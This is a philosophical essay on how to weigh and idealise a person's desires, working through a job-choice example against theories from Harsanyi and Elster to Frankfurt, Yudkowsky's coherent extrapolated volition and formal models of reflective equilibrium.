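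Under either procedure, Helen still needs a rule for combining her desires. Brandt's gives her a list of surviving desires, which she must then combine. Railton's can give her a single recommendation, but only if the adviser has already weighed career, mother and novel, and full information doesn't determine how she should weigh them. Suppose the facts lower Helen's career score for the job abroad from 10 to 9 and change nothing else. If she adds raw strengths, A and B tie at 10 and C has 9. Under the zero-one rule, C wins with 1.83 to B's 1.44 and A's 1.25. Helen may know everything about the three jobs and still have all three desires, so her choice still depends on the rule.

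### Desires excluded for other reasons

Some desires look objectionable even in people who know all the facts. If a thousand sadists would each enjoy watching one victim suffer, a rule that adds everyone's desires could favour the suffering. Harsanyi counted only people's "true" preferences, those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy and malice. In his view, the moral community still includes a malicious person, except for the hostile part of that person's personality.

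Robert Goodin defended a similar policy in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued for filtering preferences before adding them, rather than adding them all and then using rights to limit what the total can justify. One of his reasons was that people have preferences about their own preferences, so they may themselves want some of this filtering.

Under Harsanyi's exclusion, everyone still counts equally in the sum, but a malicious desire has zero weight, however strong it is. James would have included the sadists' demands and weighed them against the victim's. Harsanyi's rule protects the victim better, but it relies on a judgement about which desires deserve to count, and we cannot derive that judgement from how strong the desires are.

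The rule is harder to justify when the question is what is good for one person. Suppose two points of Helen's career score for the job abroad come from wanting to make a rival miserable. Without them, A's total falls from 11 to 9, and B wins with 10. The rival's interests are a good reason not to act on the spite, but they don't show that satisfying it would do Helen no good, and the sum was supposed to measure her own good.

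*Adaptive preferences* are preferences people form by adjusting to what they can get. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has shaped those wants. He distinguished this process, which people don't notice, from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Beth's pill, which removes her wish for freedom, is closer to deliberate training, but it is about as troubling.

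Martha Nussbaum discusses Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala who carried bricks for years for less pay than the men and did not complain. Nussbaum argues from such cases that preferences cannot be the basis of justice, and she proposes a list of capabilities that every person should have. Harriet Baber replied in 2007 that women in this position may be making the best of bad options. Accepting low pay when the alternative is no pay doesn't show that someone prefers low pay to high pay. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that it is often reasonable to adapt one's desires to one's circumstances. If a short man loses interest in professional basketball, for example, his desires have not obviously been distorted.

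In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) rejects attempts to erase or replace adaptive attitudes by imagining people under ideal conditions of autonomy. He thinks a theory without idealisation can explain why a person's well-being should not be limited to fulfilling her adapted desires. This is plausible in at least some cases. For example, a woman who never wanted schooling may come to love it once she has it, and her actual attitude would then show that it is good for her.

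Excluding an adaptive preference may also fail to repair the damage. Suppose Helen's family laughed at her early stories, and that without their ridicule the novel row would give part-time work (C) a score of 7 instead of 4. If we exclude the novel because ridicule shaped her desire to write it, the totals are A 10, B 10 and C 5, so part-time work ranks last. If we instead correct for the ridicule by restoring the desire to its full strength, the totals are A 11, B 10 and C 12, so part-time work ranks first.

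In Gert's terms, a theory that excludes some desires can be impartial only among the desires it counts. It must then explain why it counts those and not others. Harsanyi's rule for selecting desires depends on what a desire is for, and Elster's depends on how it arose.

### Why idealise at all?

If something is good for Helen because she wants it, it is not obvious why it should matter what she would want under other conditions. David Enoch pressed this objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel sets it out in detail. Replacing the battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they are supposed to detect an independent fact about what is good for her. Subjectivists cannot use this reason, because they hold that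 her desires make things good for her.

Enoch considers other reasons for idealising desires. One is that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that. Another is that people trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing, but he takes this to show that they implicitly believe in values independent of their desires. He concedes that his argument does not refute philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many full-information theorists, including Brandt and Railton, present their theories as revisions of this kind.

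Sobel's own reply starts with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between samples and try them in different orders. These precautions make sense even if there is no right answer apart from her liking, because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour. Full information is similarly meant to give a person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of an option. If Helen wants the job abroad because she wrongly thinks it is a research job, then in a sense her desire isn't for that job.

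This is a good but limited answer to Enoch's objection. It justifies giving Helen an accurate view of her options, but it justifies making her calmer, kinder or more consistent only if that helps her see them accurately. *a defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones, and Sobel's reason supports only the informed kind. His reason may not even require full information. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis asked only for accurate imagination, and Bernard Williams only for freedom from false belief.

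Enoch also claims that only actual desires connect a person to her own good closely enough. Sobel finds this implausible, because a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes, and nobody feels alienated by asking local people to recommend a restaurant. The title of Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows that he did not concede.

### Can anyone have the perfect forecast?

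Sobel admits that his reason for idealising loses its force if an idealisation cannot provide the forecast. He had argued in 1994 that such a forecast might be impossible, using the example of first kisses. Once someone has experienced many possible first kisses, she can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. Some experiences depend on ignorance or inexperience, so nobody can learn what all of them are like by living through them in turn.

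Helen's options have this problem too. Part of the experience of writing the novel would be working for years without knowing whether anyone will read it. An adviser who remembers a successful career abroad, and knows how the novel sold, cannot feel that uncertainty as Helen would. The adviser could read a description of it, but the reason for seeking vivid experience was that descriptions leave something out. She could instead live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then be comparing the lives while holding the memories of all of them at once, and it is unclear why her preferences in that state would be reliable.

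Connie Rosati raised a further problem in 1995. People's characters affect how they respond to information, and acquiring this much information would change Helen's character. The adviser might then be so unlike Helen that the adviser's recommendations would lack authority. Railton can reply that the adviser considers Helen's situation and not her own. But the adviser must still decide what matters in that situation, and her decision would depend on her changed character.

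These objections are weaker against modest claims. Helen doesn't need every possible experience to learn that a job consists of administration, because a friend who has done it could tell her. The objections are strongest when two lives are both attractive and differ in ways she could discover only by living them, and those are the cases where she most needs help.

The order in which she learns things may also matter. If she first imagines a year looking after her mother, she may then think of going abroad as desertion. If she first imagines a year abroad, coming home may seem like confinement. The two orders could leave her with the same facts but different desires. Averaging over all the orders would require a weight for each one. If we count only the desires she would have after every order, there might be none left that rank the three jobs.

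### Choosing the conditions

Someone must also decide which conditions count as better. Helen could reflect alone or argue with others, while calm or while grieving. She could give up strong intuitions to be consistent, or keep them and tolerate some conflict. Facts about the jobs don't settle these choices. If there is no independent truth about what she should want, we can't pick the method most likely to find it.

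She could choose the method using her present views, but she may be as torn about how to decide as she is about the jobs. Those views would also go uncorrected, unlike all her other desires. If a method she approved of implied that she should stop caring about the novel, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

Her idealised views could select the method of idealising instead, but we can't work out what those views are until we have chosen a method. Requiring her to approve of the method afterwards doesn't help much, because a process that turned her into a single-minded careerist would probably leave her grateful for it. We could add more time for reflection and more advisers to check the first ones, but wherever we stopped, we could still ask whether another check would change the result.

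Reasonable methods of idealising desires may well agree on a good deal. Hardly any of them would have Helen take a dangerous job that she wants only because she misread the advertisement. This agreement is useful, and it fits Levi's suggestion that a person may rule out some options without ranking the rest. But agreement about bad options doesn't show that the methods would agree about A, B and C.

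### Doing without idealisation

Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarises his argument that subjectivists need not count the attitudes a person would have if she were fully informed or rational. The 2019 article he refers to proposes *same world subjectivism*, which judges what happens in a possible life by the attitudes the person has in that life. Pineapple is good for someone who would love it, because he loves it in the life where he eats it. Marrying an incompatible sweetheart is not good for someone who dislikes the marriage once he is in it. The theory gives the results that made idealisation attractive, using only attitudes that people have in the lives it assesses.

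Correcting other mistakes doesn't require a special theory either. If Helen wants to do research and the job abroad involves none, the job doesn't satisfy her desire, and correcting her score for it only corrects a belief about means. Donald Hubin defends a similar view about reasons for action, on which a person's actual intrinsic desires have authority and information only helps to satisfy them. Enoch objects that this view also needs a justification, because it privileges some actual desires over others. But someone who wants something only as a means would normally accept that she loses her reason to want it if she learns it won't work.

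Dale Dorsey thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose, because idealisation can play more than one role in building a subjectivist theory.

On balance, Lin's approach seems better than full information for deciding whether a single thing would be good for Helen, because it avoids the adviser and the choice of conditions. But it has the same weakness as Bykvist's method of judging each life by the attitudes within it, since a job could score highly by changing Helen until she liked it. It also gives no rule for adding up her several attitudes within each life.

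### Zuboff's perfect grasp

If full information could determine the weights as well as the desires, that last difficulty would disappear. Zuboff argues for something close to this in *A Justification of Moral Values*. He imagines a man, Gyges, who can earn £10 by pressing a button that will kill a distant stranger. Gyges runs no risk of punishment, and a hypnotist is ready to remove any guilt. Zuboff wants to show that Gyges has a reason not to press the button even if he feels no sympathy for the stranger.

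Zuboff's argument begins with a man who wants to drink what he thinks is hot chocolate but is actually hot mud, so he doesn't really want to drink it. Zuboff generalises that a person's only real desires are those he would have with a perfect grasp of everything involved. Perfectly grasping a conscious being includes grasping what it is like to be that being, with the full force of its motives. A perfect grasp of the world would therefore include everyone's experience from the inside, and would be the same whoever had it. Zuboff concludes that it would produce a desire to reconcile everyone's interests, and that this is what each person, including Gyges, really wants.

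Zuboff first had the idea while talking to a friend, Rob, who was stealing comic books from an employer he disliked. Rob said he would never steal from people he cared about, such as their friend Bert. When Zuboff pressed him, Rob agreed that what mattered was that Bert was likeable, not that Rob happened to have noticed it. So Rob might be stealing from strangers he would like if he met them, and thus acting against his own wishes. This part of the argument is persuasive, but it only shows that Rob should extend his concern to people who have the features he already cares about, such as being likeable, which the employer was not.

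Zuboff needs the perfect grasp to include the employer, but it requires much more than the hot chocolate example supports. The man's desire for chocolate depends on a belief about what is in the cup, not about what strangers are feeling, so learning their feelings wouldn't correct it in the same way.

A person could also grasp a stranger's pain completely and still care more about her own. Zuboff replies that other people's experiences are as real as one's own, and that someone who fully grasped both could not discount either. But someone can accept that two pains are equally real and care more about one because it is hers. Zuboff's separate theory that there is only one subject of experience, to whom all pains belong, would answer this objection. He says his argument doesn't need the theory, but without it he has little to say to someone who thinks it matters which pain is hers. Rabinowicz's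 doubt about Hare applies here too, since understanding a sadist's desire need not make anyone share it.

Unlike Harsanyi, Zuboff does not exclude sadistic desires at the start. He puts the sadist's pleasure and the victim's pain into the same reconciliation, and expects it to favour sadism only where someone can channel it harmlessly. He does not reject sadistic pleasure on the ground that it seems impossible to enjoy a victim's pain while fully feeling it, because the same reasoning would condemn crosswords, which nobody could enjoy if they already knew the solution.

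He admits that the perfect grasp may be logically impossible, because it would have to include incompatible experiences at once, such as scratching an itch and leaving it alone. He thinks it can still define our real desires. This is hard to accept, because an impossible state gives us no definite set of desires to consult. He also accepts that a rock would have the same real desires as Rob, since the perfect grasp is the same wherever it starts. But then nothing about Helen affects what her real desires are, so a theory based on them no longer makes her good depend on what she wants.

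Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show how to reconcile the interests. Zuboff describes the process as a "creative discovery of the fittest plan". He also allows that people will arrive at utilitarian, egalitarian or libertarian views depending on how much they emphasise the boundaries between persons. Those views weight the same interests differently.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

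Zuboff lets idealisation erase the individual, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to keep idealisation tied to what the person wants it to do. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed giving a very powerful artificial intelligence the goal of acting on what humanity would want under better conditions. He introduces the idea with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B.

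Harder cases need a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. It uses knowledge of Fred's mind and the world to work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he was. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his actual motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky does not count the desire to kill Steve as part of Fred's volition if Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded.

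Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong in extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. Helen's volition would have high spread if slightly different extrapolations of her chose different jobs. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Her volition would be muddled if she would long for home while abroad and for the job abroad while at home. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He described these measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

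They are useful because they show when idealisation has failed to produce an answer, but they also affect the weights. When combining many people's volitions, Yudkowsky gives more influence to strong, settled wishes and less to muddled opposition. Applying this to Helen's desires could give the novel less influence because she feels ambivalent about it. But people are often most ambivalent about the things they care about most, so muddle is not good evidence that a desire deserves less weight.

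Yudkowsky also has spread and distance weaken warnings more slowly than recommendations to act. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not a reason to fill our lives with them. When the result is too chaotic, the artificial intelligence should stop or ask for help. This caution is sensible for a machine that could reshape the world, but Helen can't postpone her decision without losing some of her options. Among friends, he recommends even more restraint, and would not extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where they would readily agree.

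His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who know everything the machine knows, can consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. The machine would act only to the extent that most of the people it extrapolates would want the same thing. A commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, objects that coherence becomes harder the further we extrapolate, and would combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. Helen would then have to combine her three desires before correcting them, which requires the rule she is still looking for.

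Yudkowsky partly answers the question of who chooses the conditions. Fred's volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so before the dynamic works out what Fred wants, it checks whether he would want a given desire included. This approach respects Fred more than Zuboff's perfect grasp does. But if Helen is unsure whether her ambition belongs to the person she wants to be, she must settle that before the procedure can determine which job she should take.

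## Letting the person's own reflection set the weights

### Wanting to want

Helen could ask which of her desires she wants to have, to find out whether her ambition belongs to the person she wants to be. This kind of question is central to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are for things like a job or a drink, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. In his best-known example, an unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. For Frankfurt, this makes the desire to abstain more truly the addict's own.

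Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his account suggests counting the desires a person wants to be moved by and discounting the rest. Helen, rather than a philosopher, would then set the weights.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is itself only a desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't explain why it should have authority over the others. Suppose Helen wishes she were less ambitious. If this wish is a fourth desire that counts against the job abroad (A), a strength of 0.5 leaves A ahead of the post near her mother (B) by 10.5 to 10, and a strength of 2 puts B ahead by 10 to 9. If the wish can cancel her career scores altogether, the totals are A 1, B 6 and C 9, so she should take the part-time work and write the novel (C). The wish itself doesn't determine which of these treatments is right.

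Helen may also want both to keep her ambition, because it gets her out of bed, and to lose it, because it makes her envious. A third-order desire could favour one side, but she might be divided about that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider desires of any higher order.

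In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared such a person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she is confident that more checks would give the same answer. But a sum has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it. If the right weights are whatever Helen settles on, her confidence that she won't change her mind may only mean that she is tired of thinking about it.

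Second-order desires might not help Helen anyway, because she may well endorse all three of her first-order desires. Frankfurt distinguished people who need to rank the desires they accept from people who, like the unwilling addict, need to disown one. Endorsement is good at identifying which desires to disown, but it doesn't rank the ones Helen accepts.

Watson himself proposed separating what a person wants from what she values, meaning what she judges to be worth having or doing. This distinction explains why some attitudes have authority over others. But a preference-based theory can't simply adopt it, because the theory was meant to work without judgments about which goals are worth having.

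### Preferring a whole life

Parfit considered giving authority to global preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he would always supply. A *summative* theory, which adds up the satisfactions and frustrations in a life, seems to favour accepting. If the morning desire has strength 5, and each day also frustrates a wish of strength 4 not to be addicted, you gain 1 a day, or 365 a year. Parfit thinks most people would refuse. A *global* theory fits their refusal, because it counts which life they prefer and ignores their desire each morning.

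Heathwood considers a rival solution that uses second-order desires. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if she wants to have that desire, so satisfying the craving does the addict no good. But the view also implies that satisfying a desire never benefits an animal, or a person who lives in the moment and never reflects on what she wants. Global preferences have a similar drawback, since some people don't have them and some creatures can't. One could ask which lives they would prefer if they had global preferences, but this brings back the difficulties of idealisation.

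Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also question whether global preferences should always take priority over local ones. Helen might prefer the life of a struggling novelist because she likes the idea of it, but then wish she were elsewhere every time she sat down to write. Her preference about her whole life is not obviously the better guide.

Heathwood suggests that the addiction case may not require global preferences. As Parfit describes the addict, she is disposed to take the drug but finds nothing appealing in it, so a theory that counts only genuine attraction would give her craving no weight. This explanation seems better because it shows why the offer is bad without letting a preference about her life as a whole override her day-to-day desires.

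### Caring about how goods add up

Global preferences already combine Helen's desires, but she could care about how the good and bad in her life combine without having ranked any lives. Frugé argues in *Aggregating Personal Value* that how well off she is overall depends on what she cares about in this way. Suppose a cup of coffee gives someone 7 units of good because it is tasty and 5 units of bad because it burns her tongue. Her liking for the taste and her dislike of the pain don't determine whether the 5 should cancel some of the 7. Frugé thinks that the rule for combining them is whichever one she values, whereas philosophers usually assume that one rule applies to everyone, such as adding up the goods, giving extra weight to the prime of life, or penalising any decline.

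His argument extends two familiar reasons for thinking that a person's good depends on her attitudes. The first is that nothing can be good for Helen if she is indifferent to it. It would then be odd if her goods combined in a way she didn't care about. The second is that attitudes are natural parts of the world, so they can explain why something is good for her without appeal to a mysterious law of value. How her goods combine needs a similar explanation.

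Frugé adds that the best shape for a life seems to vary from one individual to another. Any decline may make someone worse off if she has organised her life around avoiding loss, but perhaps not if she wants as much good as possible. His cat perhaps cares only about the total good in its life, and a lobster may have no overall well-being.

Suppose a life abroad would give Helen 9, 8 and 7 units of well-being over the next three decades, and a writing life would give her 5, 7 and 9. The totals are 24 and 21. If she also values improvement, and gives a weight of k to each unit gained or lost between the first decade and the last, the scores become:

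abroad = 24 − 2k

writing = 21 + 4k

The writing life is better for Helen if k is more than 0.5. Frugé accepts that people often care about both the total and the trend without deciding how to balance them, and concludes that their overall well-being is then indeterminate. Helen's attitudes may well be too imprecise to determine whether k is above or below 0.5.

An opponent could keep simple addition and treat a love of improvement as one more attitude that makes some things good for the person who has it. Frugé replies that this leads to a paradox. Suppose someone values an even life and has had one so far. If the evenness gives her a bonus of 2, her life is no longer even, so she loses the bonus, which makes her life even again. Frugé avoids the paradox by limiting the attitude to particular goods and bads, excluding the overall value that results from it. But the opponent could similarly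 say that the person values evenness in all her goods apart from the bonus.

A more serious difficulty is that people's attitudes to aggregation change. Frugé proposes a function that takes a person's pattern of attitudes over time and determines which rule applies to her now. She doesn't have to value this function, because requiring that would start a regress. He says her attitudes implicitly establish it, but it is hard to see how this differs from a theorist supplying it. He also excludes some attitudes, such as regarding a collection of bad things as good overall, because he thinks they pull a person in two directions at once.

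His theory also doesn't help with Helen's three desires, because it starts from numbers that already combine different goods. The 9 units for her first decade abroad, for example, cover both a good career and a neglected mother. Frugé could say that Helen may also care about how simultaneous goods combine, but she would still first need to measure the career and the neglect on a common scale.

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder argues that Helen has a reason to do something if it would promote the object of one of her desires, but that the weight of the reason is not proportional to the strength of the desire. A weak desire can therefore give her a weighty reason. On his view, one reason outweighs another if there are better reasons to give it more weight in deliberation. Comparing those further reasons may require still others, but the series ends at a comparison where all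 the reasons are on one side.

This is a better way to end a regress than refusing to go further, and it explains why Helen can discount her strong desire to impress a former colleague. But when she weighs her career against her mother, there may be reasons on both sides at every level. Schroeder also counts only the right kind of reasons for giving weight, which are those that anyone would share just by deliberating. If these reasons fix the weights, the weights come from what deliberation requires of everyone rather than from Helen in particular.

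### Reflective equilibrium

In Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts her particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit, and no single attitude has the authority to settle the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the usual procedure begins with *considered judgements*, which a person makes when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also sets aside judgements made with little confidence. She then looks for principles that would explain her judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, she may revise either.

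In a *narrow* equilibrium, she fits principles to her initial judgements and makes only minor corrections. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Rawls favoured the wide kind, though he doubted that anyone could complete it.

Helen can't fully meet his conditions, because she has a great deal to gain or lose from judgements about her own life. But suppose she starts with three judgements that she holds firmly:

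- A faint wish for sunshine should not decide where she lives.
- She should not leave her mother for the job abroad, so B is better than A.
- Giving up the job abroad to write a novel would be foolish, so A is better than C.

The judgement about sunshine counts against the zero-one rule, which can exaggerate faint wishes. She therefore tries adding raw strengths, which gives A 11, B 10 and C 9. This fits her judgement about the novel but not the one about leaving her mother. She then considers the principle that a desire to help someone who depends on her should count double. The totals become A 11, B 16 and C 14, so B now beats A, as she thought it should, but C also beats A.

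This conflict gives her a reason to reconsider her judgement about the novel. She had been comparing the novel alone with the job abroad, and had forgotten that part-time work would also leave her time for her mother. If she gives up that judgement, her other judgements fit the principle, which recommends B.

She could also have kept all three judgements by giving her mother's row a weight of 1.25, which makes the totals A 11, B 11.5 and C 10.25. Any weight between about 1.17 and 1.4 would work, but the only reason to choose one is that it fits her judgements. Or she could have kept the raw sum and decided that her judgement about leaving her mother came from guilt, in which case she should go abroad. Each of these adjustments would make her principles and judgements agree, but they don't all favour the same job.

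### A formal model

Helen needs a way to compare these adjustments. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer can follow. The model has a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments linking them. An agent starts with *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, which may contradict one another in ways she hasn't noticed. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. She chooses the theory that scores best given her current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

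The score combines three measures:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

account = 1 − (D/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)²

N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. D measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. It increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted. The theory has p principles, which imply c sentences (including the principles themselves). L is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. The three α weights sum to 1.

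One of their examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The agent starts out committed to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She first adopts 2 and 3 as principles. She then accepts everything that follows from them, which means reversing her view on 4. Next, she drops 3 from the theory, because the gain in simplicity outweighs the slightly worse fit. Finally, she gives up 3 as a commitment too, because her theory no longer supports it. The scores after the four steps are 0.970, 0.987, 0.991 and 0.992, respectively.

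Each step picks the best available option, so the score never falls. Since there are finitely many possible states, the process always ends. But the theory consisting of sentences 1 and 7 was just as good at the first step, and the model breaks ties at random. If that theory had been selected, the agent could have ended with a view based on sentence 1, which contradicts the view she reached.

The result also depends on the α weights, so a method that was supposed to help Helen find weights requires another set of weights. According to the formulas, the agent gives up sentence 3 at the end only if faithfulness weighs less than a third as much as account. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.10, and systematicity 0.53 instead of 0.55, she would keep the sentence.

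Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and mention three options: the method could include particular weights, the weights could depend on the topic, or each person could choose her own. They concede that leaving the choice to the person may make the method seem quite arbitrary. If Helen used reflective equilibrium to choose the α weights, she would already need α weights to do it.

The measure of systematicity is also crude. A theory with only one principle always scores 1, however little follows from it. Helen's rule with a weight of 1.25 would therefore score the same as the rule that doubles the weight, even though she chose 1.25 only to fit her judgements. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list of sentences, but then someone has to decide beforehand which principles are too complicated. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart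 and colleagues note that it would be easy to give each commitment a strength, but they chose not to in order to limit the number of parameters.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of the runs, the final state had the highest possible score. Of those final states, 75% were *full equilibria*, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. When they varied the α weights at random instead, the figures fell to 88% and 65%. The process is therefore good at finding high-scoring states, at least in small examples, but this doesn't show that a high score is worth having.

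Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium leads different people to different conclusions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments and two random starting points for each. Each pair of starting points could represent two people, or Helen on a good day and a bad one. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of these led to only one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of these pairs.

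Partial agreement was more common. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. He attributes the increase to systematicity, which rules out many theories that people might otherwise disagree about.

He also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only about 22 of these equilibria were different. But in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views but hardly any single view. If Helen asks only whether she should go abroad, a yes and a no could each be part of some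 equilibrium.

Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because people who discover that they disagree can keep reflecting, whereas the agents in his simulations never meet. But in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model and found that communities have a surprisingly hard time settling on a small number of equilibria, even when each member is guaranteed to reach one.

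These percentages are a poor guide to how often real people would agree, because the arguments were random and the lists had only seven sentences. Freivogel also chose the α weights by searching for values that often produce full equilibria. In a larger study, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model across many settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the α weights and the number of sentences.

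### Does coherence only tidy up prejudice?

Even if everyone reached the same equilibrium, their shared starting judgements might be mistaken. Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible, so making her judgements coherent might produce only a consistent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could calmly and confidently judge that killing at random is morally required, and the usual conditions on considered judgements would not exclude that judgement.

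Peter Singer argues that some common judgements are products of evolution and that we should not trust them. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people even if this killed one, but would not push someone off a footbridge for the same result. Singer thinks only pushing arouses a strong emotional response because our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by diverting trolleys. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

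Helen's second judgement could have a similar flaw. If she grew up in a family where daughters cared for ageing parents and sons did not, she might feel sure that she shouldn't leave her mother, and her principle about dependants would make this conviction look like impartial reasoning. The principle seems more general than the judgement, but she adopted it because it agreed with the judgement.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that Helen can examine the origin of her judgement as part of the method. If she learned that she would never expect the same sacrifice from a brother, she might trust the judgement less. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer critics who want a strong filter on the starting judgements. They think the method works better if it assesses distorted judgements along the way than if it ignores them from the start, and that the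 critics neglect the method's social side. This reply is good when Helen has other judgements that conflict with the prejudice, but weaker if her family's view shaped all of them, because she might then find nothing to correct.

T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" because, he argues, every apparent alternative also relies on considered judgement. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, for example, has authority for Helen only if she judges that desires which survive repeated exposure to the facts deserve more trust than those that don't. Singer's argument depends on the judgement that a method of killing is not morally worse for having a long history. That judgement is very plausible, but he relies on it because it seems right on reflection, and reflective equilibrium starts from judgements of that kind.

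Scanlon's defence succeeds against anyone who claims to do without considered judgements. But such judgements may be unavoidable without being reliable. Scanlon accepts this, and says that a person who conscientiously reaches equilibrium is not necessarily justified in accepting the resulting principles. When two people reach different equilibria, he advises them to find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions still seem reasonable, he is willing to call both views justified.

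Critics also complain that a method which can absorb any objection is close to empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but says the method still rules out treating a class of judgements as settled in advance or excluding one from the start. So Helen can't exempt her mother's needs from scrutiny or dismiss her own ambition without considering it. But these restrictions still allow both the equilibrium in which she goes abroad and the one in which she stays near her mother.

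The order in which she forms her views may matter too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that reflection and expertise did not reduce the effect. Helen could guard against this by going through her judgements in several orders, but it is harder to guard against having already made up her mind. If she had privately accepted the job abroad, "I should go" might be the judgement she held most confidently, and she could then adjust her principles until they supported it.

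## When weighing desires becomes rationalisation

Helen can fit her weights to a decision she has already made, just as she could her principles. Suppose she accepts the job abroad on impulse and a friend asks why. With every weight at 1, that job has the highest sum, so she can say that she weighed her desires and her career outweighed the rest. Some other set of weights favours each of the other two jobs, so she could have explained taking either of them just as well. If she can set the list of desires and their weights after choosing, she can justify any choice this way, so the weighing could not have guided her choice.

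This objection contains two complaints that need separate answers. In ordinary speech, *rationalisation* means giving reasons for a choice after making it, when those reasons did not produce it. Such an account is insincere, at least in a broad sense that includes fooling oneself. Economists use the word, without criticism, for any set of preferences that fits the choices someone has made. Their kind of account may explain nothing, because it would have fitted any other choices equally well.

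Either fault can occur alone. If Helen says that she went abroad for the sunshine when she really went for her career, her account is insincere but not empty, since it implies that she would have refused the same job in a rainy city. If she sincerely says that she wanted the job abroad most, but her only evidence is that she took it, her account may still be empty.

People's choices can sometimes reveal insincerity. Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, models people who find only some of their preferences acceptable to act on. She worries that someone with an unacceptable preference may keep her choices consistent if a researcher observes several of them, so she proposes a test comparing choices made by different people. A test like this works only if people's account of their choices is specific enough for behaviour to contradict it.

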